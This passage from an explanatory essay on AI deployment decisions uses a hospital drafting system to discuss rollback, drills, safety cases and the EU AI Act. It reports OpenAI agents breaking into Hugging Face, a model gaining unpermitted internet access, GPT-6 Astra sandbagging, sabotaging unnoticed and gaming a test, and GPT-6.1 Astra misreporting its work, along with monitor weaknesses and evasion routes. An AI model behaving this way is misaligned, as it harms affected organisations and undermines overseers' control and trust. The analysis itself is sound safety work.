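OpenAI therefore needed nine days to trace the attack to its own agents. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The harm stopped because the victim noticed the attack. A patient or pharmacist may likewise be the first to notice the hospital's bad drafts, and needs a phone number that reaches someone who can withdraw the version.

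Notification can lag well behind detection. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what the agents altered, so it remains at risk after the agent has stopped.

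OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

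The hospital agent's cap of 20 messages an hour limits a one-hour fault to 20 patients, but a nine-day fault can affect 4,320. Stopping by default also suits the hospital, because its seven-day audit raises a false alarm about every 20 weeks, and returning to the old version unnecessarily that often is a minor drawback.

However, the hour starts only when the monitor detects something. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

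### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and actions) on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

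OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, on the grounds that new safety and security requirements were in place. By then it had isolated risky work more strictly, extended its monitoring and demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

About three weeks after the restart, a research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The August safeguards may have prevented other incidents, but they didn't justify confidence that models in training would stay contained. OpenAI had reduced the number of connections a model might use to reach the internet but kept some for services such as logging. When it later had teams of agents attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one,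 as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

The second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed after fixing the weaknesses and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though harder routes may exist. This time it also trains its most capable models without internet access until it judges its safeguards adequate. Removing access is a better reason to resume than a test that finds no route, because it doesn't rely on a model failing to find one. OpenAI itself made the decision to resume after both pauses.

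Anthropic chose to delay training its next model without an incident prompting it. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It applies to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Smaller research continues, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

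After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait gives people two weeks to find a fault before it can affect the next model, but it won't help with faults that take longer to find.

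The harm a pause prevents depends largely on what changes during it. If the hospital switched its system off for 11 days, it would avoid 2,200 flawed drafts, but if it then resumed using the same version, there would be 200 a day again. If it used the 11 days to halve the error rate, the improvement would prevent another 2,200 over the next 22 days of use and would continue to prevent more after that. Pauses also have drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for replies during those 11 days, and Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

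### What makes withdrawal hard

OpenAI took a day to roll back GPT-4o, even though it ran the servers and still had the previous version. Most organisations are in a weaker position to roll back a model.

Customers may have adapted their systems to the version that the provider wants to withdraw. Suppose the hospital has rewritten its prompt and reset its filter's threshold to suit a new model. If the provider then restores the old model overnight, the hospital no longer knows its filter's catch rate. The hospital should store each model version with its prompt, filter settings and test results, and roll them back together.

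A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't withdraw the model. It can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it. The time to act in the exposure relation then has no upper limit, so nearly all the protection has to come before publication. This permanence also helps deployers, because nobody can change or remove the model they have tested.

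Rollback also doesn't undo the effects of replies already sent. After seven days of the bad update at full release, 70,000 replies have gone out, about 2,100 of them flawed, and some patients are still following the flawed advice. Rereading all 70,000 at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, and reviewers with a 30% catch rate would find only 630 of the flawed ones. After the three-day release to 5% of patients, clinicians have already audited all 1,500 replies and know which patients to call. The count of flawed drafts leaves out this large benefit of staged release, which depends on a log of which version wrote each reply.

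The last difficulty is that there may be nobody to do the work by hand. If writing a reply takes three minutes longer without a draft, as assumed earlier, switching the system off would add 500 hours of work a day, enough for more than 60 extra people. A hospital that has already reassigned those people can't realistically switch the system off, even if its plan includes doing so. It could decide in advance which messages nurses would answer first, and tell the other patients that replies will be delayed or where they can get urgent help.

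### Drills

A shutdown plan usually contains guesses, such as that the on-call manager can switch versions within an hour. A drill replaces the guesses with measurements. On a day that staff don't know in advance, someone announces that the current version is giving dangerous advice about one medicine, and an observer times each step:

1. The alarm reaches a person who has the authority to withdraw the version.
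2. That person decides.
3. The old version, or no version, is in use at every clinic.
4. Drafts that were already waiting in nurses' queues are gone.
5. Staff have a list of the patients who received the suspect advice.
6. Nurses are answering urgent messages without drafts.

Suppose the switch takes ten minutes but is delayed six hours because the only person with the password is asleep. At full release, the delay would add 25 flawed drafts with the update that raises the share of flawed drafts to 3%, and 1,200 with a version that gets half its drafts wrong. Giving a second person the password would take almost no effort, but the hospital would probably not have known it was necessary.

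Some drills should take place at a weekend, because the Hugging Face intrusion began on a Saturday and OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

An announced drill tests only how staff respond to an emergency. To test detection as well, the hospital can plant errors, as it does to measure catch rates, and time how long staff take to raise the alarm. It should also run one clinic without the system for a few hours, because a discussion won't reveal that new nurses have never written a reply from scratch. The clinic needs extra staff that day, since the drill could delay an urgent reply.

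## Can evidence settle whether to deploy?

A rehearsed rollback limits the harm a bad release can do, but the hospital still has to decide whether to release the system at all. Assume that each drafted reply is worth £1 to the hospital, after the cost of review and ordinary errors, and that a severe error costs £20,000. Deployment then breaks even at one severe error in 20,000 drafts. (To keep the arithmetic short, this ignores any severe errors that nurses catch.)

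Suppose the hospital tests 30,000 drafts and finds no severe errors. By the earlier calculation, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate the system would lose £1 per draft on average, or £10,000 a day, so the hospital should wait.

The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, though, and the hospital could use its average estimate instead. If it treats every error rate as equally likely before the test (a uniform prior), then after n clean tests

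average estimate = 1 / (n + 2)

chance that the true rate exceeds r = (1 − r)^(n + 1)

With 30,000 tests, the average estimate of the rate is about 1 in 30,000. At that rate, the average gain is about 33p per draft, or £3,300 a day, so the hospital should deploy. There is still a 22% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 20,000, in which case the system does more harm than good.

Both calculations are correct. They lead to different decisions because they place the burden of proof differently.

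| Burden of proof | What the 30,000 tests show | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below break-even | It could be as high as 1 in 10,000 | Wait |
| Neither side; the hospital goes by the average | It averages 1 in 30,000 | Deploy |
| Opponents must show that the rate is probably above break-even | The chance of that is only 22% | Deploy |

Under the first two rules, fewer than about 20,000 clean tests means waiting, and more than about 60,000 means deploying. Between those numbers the two rules give different answers, so somebody has to choose a rule. One reason to put the burden of proof on supporters of deployment is that the hospital collects the £1, while a patient suffers most of the harm counted in the £20,000.

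The average also depends on the prior. A uniform prior implies that, before any tests, the hospital expected half of all drafts to contain a severe error, which is far too high for a product it would consider buying. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the average to 1 in 60,000 and the chance of exceeding break-even to 8%. But if the previous version made one severe error in 10,000 tests, and the hospital adds those tests to the new ones under the uniform prior, the average rises to 1 in 20,000, the break-even rate.

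### Can testers leave the decision to others?

Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

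The hospital's decision fits this argument. The routing example assumed that a severe error costs £50,000. At that cost, break-even is 1 in 50,000, so an average estimate of 1 in 30,000 becomes a reason to wait, even though the tests are the same and only the cost of a mistake has changed.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. The same result may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. On this view, the hospital's testers should report the 22% and let its managers decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey answered that having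 a degree of belief doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, and Douglas argues that scientists face it long before they calculate a final probability. In studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists disagreed about which rat liver slides showed cancer. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous than one who doesn't.

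The hospital's graders face the same choice. Suppose three of the 30,000 drafts give a correct dose but leave out the daily maximum. If the graders count these as severe errors, the average estimate rises from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 7,500. The testers could follow Jeffrey's advice and report both figures, which works well for one borderline question. But they also have to choose the test messages, the graders and the prior, and a report that covered every combination would be too long for managers to use. Douglas seems right that some of these choices must stay with the testers, who should at least explain them.

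### When is another test worth the delay?

The hospital could also test more before it decides. The benefit of more testing, called the value of information, comes entirely from the chance that the result will change the decision. Suppose the hospital goes by the average estimate and would deploy today, but is considering testing another 30,000 drafts first.

| Severe errors in the new test | Chance | New average estimate | Decision |
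| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 60,000 | Deploy |
| 1 | 25% | 1 in 30,000 | Deploy |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1 in 20,000 | Either |
| 3 or more | 12.5% | 1 in 15,000 or worse | Don't deploy |

Only the result in the last row would change the decision. Averaged over all possible results, being able to stop in that case is worth about 8p per draft, or £830 a day. If the hospital expects to replace this version in a year, that adds up to about £300,000. Physicians would need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 drafts, which would cost £150,000 at £60 an hour.

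The test is worth running only if it takes less than about 37 days, because the hospital forgoes an average of £3,300 for every day it waits. If the hospital expected to replace the version after six months, the test's benefit would be about £150,000, which would barely cover the physicians' pay even if the results came back at once. A perfect test, one that revealed the true error rate, would be worth about £540,000 over the year, so the hospital should never pay more than that for any test.

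Some tests can't change the decision. Suppose a hospital has run 30,000 clean tests and will deploy only if the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is below 1 in 20,000. Another 10,000 clean tests would lower the bound only to 1 in 13,300, so the hospital still wouldn't deploy. It needs 30,000 more, and it has about an even chance of completing them without a severe error. Now suppose the system answers only questions about appointments, and its worst error costs £500. Break-even is then 1 in 500, and another 1,000 tests would have to contain at least 62 such errors to change the decision. That is practically impossible after 30,000 clean tests, so the hospital should stop testing and deploy.

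### Comparison with what the hospital does now

So far the calculation has treated the alternative to the system as free of severe errors. But nurses who write replies without a draft make mistakes too, just as Penda's clinicians did without AI Consult. If the current way of working has its own rate of severe errors, then

break-even rate = current rate of severe errors + value per draft / cost per severe error

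Suppose nurses working alone make one severe error in 20,000 replies. The system's break-even rate of severe errors then doubles to 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 tests without a severe error are just enough to satisfy even the strict rule. All three rules now support deployment, so the hospital no longer has to settle who bears the burden of proof.

That makes the nurses' error rate as important as the system's, and it is just as hard to measure. If nurses write 500 replies a day without drafts, as suggested earlier to keep up their skills, they will have written 30,000 after 60 days. If 1 in 20,000 contained a severe error, there would be only one or two such errors among them, so the estimate would be very rough.

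The kinds of harm may also differ even when the rates are equal. Different nurses tend to make different mistakes, while a generative system can repeat a mistake with every patient who asks a similar question. Similarly, a software fault in self-driving cars can affect every car that runs the software. Dai and colleagues cite a recall of Waymo's cars, disclosed in December 2025, over a software problem that could make them drive past stopped school buses.

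The comparison can also be too easy to pass. If the clinic is badly understaffed, almost any system might do better than its exhausted nurses. The hospital should then compare the system with other ways to spend the same money, such as hiring two more nurses.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings all this evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It usually starts with one main claim, such as "this system is safe enough to draft replies that nurses approve", and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one has evidence behind it. Part of the hospital's case might look like this, with invented figures:

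| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 draft in 20,000 contains a severe error | 60,000 clean tests | Real messages resemble the test messages |
| Nurses catch at least 30% of flawed drafts | Planted errors | Real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones |
| Staff can withdraw a bad version within an hour | Timed drills | Somebody notices that the version is bad |

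The format makes weak points easier to find. A reader who doubts that real messages resemble the test messages can see which claim depends on that assumption, which a list of test scores would not show.

A common objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write one usually want the system to go ahead, so they look for evidence that it is safe and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case had recently been completed when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe and publish both arguments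 together.

An untested assumption can keep the estimated error rate high even after a great deal of testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that real messages differ from the test messages in a way that raises the rate of severe errors to 1 in 1,000. Even after 60,000 clean tests, the average estimate is then about 1 in 8,700, far above break-even. Millions more clean tests would only bring it down to 1 in 10,000, because they would not show whether real messages differ from the test messages. The hospital would have to be about 97% sure that the two match before the average fell below 1 in 20,000. It would do better to spend the money on checking whether they do.

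OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They also call for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to halt further progress if this exceeds set limits. This at least addresses the assumption, behind most of the other tests, that the model does not recognise them as tests.

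Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers review the safety case before a training run, and any one of them can veto it. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. These rules should make it harder for one enthusiastic team to approve its own project. But the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same document, so they may well miss the same problems.

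OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It had introduced them by mid-November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and each model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

### Developers' own thresholds

The hospital can calculate its break-even rate because it has quantified the harm of a severe error. Developers of the most capable models mostly don't attempt this for catastrophes. Instead, they name dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to certain safeguards if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and reports that METR proposed the approach in 2023.

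OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is deployed, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards are necessary.

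The threshold for dangerous capability is partly a matter of opinion. In one biology test for GPT-6 Astra, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and lower scores are better. OpenAI set the danger threshold at 9.40 after comparing it with a simpler prediction method, discussing it internally and surveying 14 outside experts. Astra did much worse, scoring 13.13, so it did not reach the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that setting a threshold for this task is difficult. It also describes an older test that the company has retired, partly because some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

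Developers can also change thresholds for reasons unrelated to the evidence. AiNews quotes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm the release. The clause is understandable in a competitive market, but it makes the risk OpenAI accepts depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

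On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building systems beyond a set level of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

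### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged separately what Astra can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, without waiting for proof, the company tightened security at once and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls.

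By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. Trials by OpenAI's own experts were more convincing. Given a goal but no expert guidance, Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours. After the experts realised that this build lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

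Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Someone could reasonably argue from these results that Astra fell short of "many" hardened systems, a word the threshold doesn't define, but OpenAI chose the higher level. Rudner's argument would support that choice, because a false alarm means some delay and extra security for the company, while a miss could expose critical systems to attack.

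The decision to release Astra rests on the other judgement, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. There was good evidence of improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

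Other evidence supported the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

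OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced security functions, which lowers the risk under any reading of the evidence. The standard "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had treated doubt about Astra's capabilities as a reason for caution in August, but it went ahead in September despite new doubts about monitoring because it judged that the improvements and other safeguards outweighed those doubts.

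### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue with a task without asking for permission. It was also better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These results may be connected, since a model that works around obstacles is more likely to work around limits its user wanted it to respect.

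*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reports its work to users. Jain gave no score, so the public can't tell whether the model missed the bar by a little or a lot. Jain described safety and alignment as a trade-off, and the judgement was that the gains didn't justify the losses.

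OpenAI's decision to shelve the successor to GPT-6 Astra is easier to understand because customers already had Astra and lost only the improvement in finishing tasks. OpenAI could also still release a better model later, since it hopes to train new models from the same base, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Nobody will find out whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. If it had released a harmful model, users would have reported the harm, but there is no way to observe that a withheld model would have been safe. A company that learns only from visible mistakes could therefore become too cautious over time, although competition encourages it to release models.

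### Anthropic's comparisons between models

Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions). That earlier assessment in effect served as the threshold for Opus 5.

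This saves a lot of testing, and it is reasonable when the two models are similar. But if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 too. Small differences can also accumulate. If each new model were 20% riskier than the one before, which tests might easily miss, the fifth successor would be about 2.5 times as risky as the original. The hospital would have the same problem if it compared each update only with the previous version, so it should also compare each one with the first version it approved.

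Developers can also change the wording of a threshold. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons for that model. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people who want to build such weapons. It is now whether the model could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy, and objects that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself.

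Anthropic could defend the new wording if a shortage of experts is what prevents such attacks, but the critic disputes that. Either way, the same test results could put a model over the threshold under one wording and not the other. A developer that rewords a threshold could avoid much of the suspicion by reporting whether its latest models would have crossed the old one.

Anthropic has also made two release decisions about one model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of that model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. To decide who should have the model, Anthropic therefore needs evidence about the safeguards and the users as well as tests of what the model can do.

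### Precaution, gradual release and outside evaluators

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. In the hospital's formula, the break-even rate of severe errors is £1 divided by the cost of one such error. If that cost rises to £20 million, the hospital needs a rate below 1 in 20 million, and it would take about 60 million tests without a severe error to show this. For a catastrophe that affects everyone, no practical number of tests would be enough. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could become hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future.

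Waiting can also harm people. A patient who waits three days for a reply about chest pain may come to more harm than one who gets an imperfect reply in an hour. Those who decide to wait also need to say what evidence would justify going ahead. Otherwise the delay can become permanent without anyone having to defend it.

Supporters of gradual deployment reply that some evidence exists only in real use. If the hospital gives the system to 5% of patients, it will have 30,000 real drafts after 60 days. It would then no longer have to assume that test messages resemble real ones, an assumption that mattered more than another million tests. If clinicians read every draft before it is sent, the trial needn't expose patients to much extra risk. If clinicians read the drafts only after they are sent, the hospital should expect one severe error during the trial at its average estimate and three at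 the upper bound. It would have to be willing to explain those errors to the patients affected.

Dai and colleagues sensibly propose that a system gain more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a named person to escalate to. But gradual release can't protect against harm that occurs before release, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer has to make a kind of deployment decision before connecting a model to anything.

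Without an outside check, a developer that accepts the burden of proof also decides whether it has met it. Outside evaluators can help, as Irregular did when its finding about hardened targets complicated OpenAI's own conclusion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. OpenAI has called for international standards, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these wouldn't automatically require review or approval before release.

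Evaluators often depend on the developer for access and may need its permission to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can check whether a system meets a threshold that somebody else has written down, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people stand to gain and lose. The hospital could therefore agree on its break-even rate with patients' representatives before testing starts, and have outside clinicians grade the borderline drafts without knowing how many severe errors would stop the release.

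## What does the law require of human oversight?

So far the hospital has set its own standards for testing, review and release, but the law also has requirements. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, so suppose the hospital network is in the EU. The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

### Which generative systems are high-risk?

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an organisation deciding whether a system is high-risk starts with the purpose the provider specifies, so generating text doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. The same language model can fall outside the high-risk rules when it drafts a newsletter and inside them when it ranks job applicants.

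An AI system can fall into the Act's high-risk class in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second is through product law. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product.

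A system that answers questions about opening hours falls under neither route. A system that decides which patient with chest pain a doctor sees first might fall under Annex III, because RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that emergency triage systems "may qualify". If the provider intends the system to recommend treatment for individual patients, it may well be medical device software and fall under product law.

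Small differences in purpose can change whether a system counts as high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a public authority's system as high-risk if it checks whether people are eligible for a mammogram before inviting them. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses its output to set priorities.

The hospital can also become a provider, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot for emergency triage. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider must then share its technical documentation and the system's known failure modes, and give access for testing. It does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a term takes on a provider's duties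 without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators fast-tracked the Omnibus to beat that deadline, and the law entered into force six days before it. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

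The delay covers Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 26, on deployers. It doesn't cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, which are in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the Omnibus doesn't address keep their original dates, so these two articles have formally applied since August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also delayed.

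Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption could last for years for ordinary software, but a generative system may lose it much sooner, since a new underlying model could well count as a significant change. The hospital might not know that the model had changed.

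### What the provider must build in

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They have to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

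| What Article 14 requires | What it could mean at the hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The nurse knows that the system can't see prescriptions from other clinics |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to approve drafts without checking them |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a confidence score refers to the dose or only to the wording |
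| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can discard a draft and write her own reply |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | When staff stop the system, waiting messages go to nurses and don't disappear |

A safe state is harder to define for the agent that handles repeat prescriptions. If staff stop it halfway through a request, it may have ordered the medicine without booking the blood test that the patient needs first.

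The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is the weakest of the five, because awareness doesn't prevent the bias. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did much worse with flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning, but the hospital decides whether a nurse has 30 seconds or three minutes for each draft. The requirement is also difficult to enforce, because an inspector can confirm that the warning exists but not that the nurse still has it in mind at her 300th draft.

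Article 14 requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, since a second person who simply trusted the first would add no protection. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

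### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists no minimum time per review or required catch rate, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. The Omnibus softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. It did not change the requirement that overseers be competent.

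The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The hospital therefore needs a workable shutdown plan for legal reasons too.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. For the hospital, six months of logs would cover about 1.8 million drafts. That is long enough to find the bad reply when a patient falls ill six weeks after receiving it. But by the earlier calculation, detecting seven extra emergency visits a week would take about 20 months. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would by then have deleted most of the logs from that period.

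### Monitoring and incident reports

Deployers see how a system performs in use, but providers are usually the ones who can fix it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from deployers, and to have a written plan for doing so. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, guidance and a template for the plan are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The quality of the data will still depend on what hospitals measure and whether they record errors.

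Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines:

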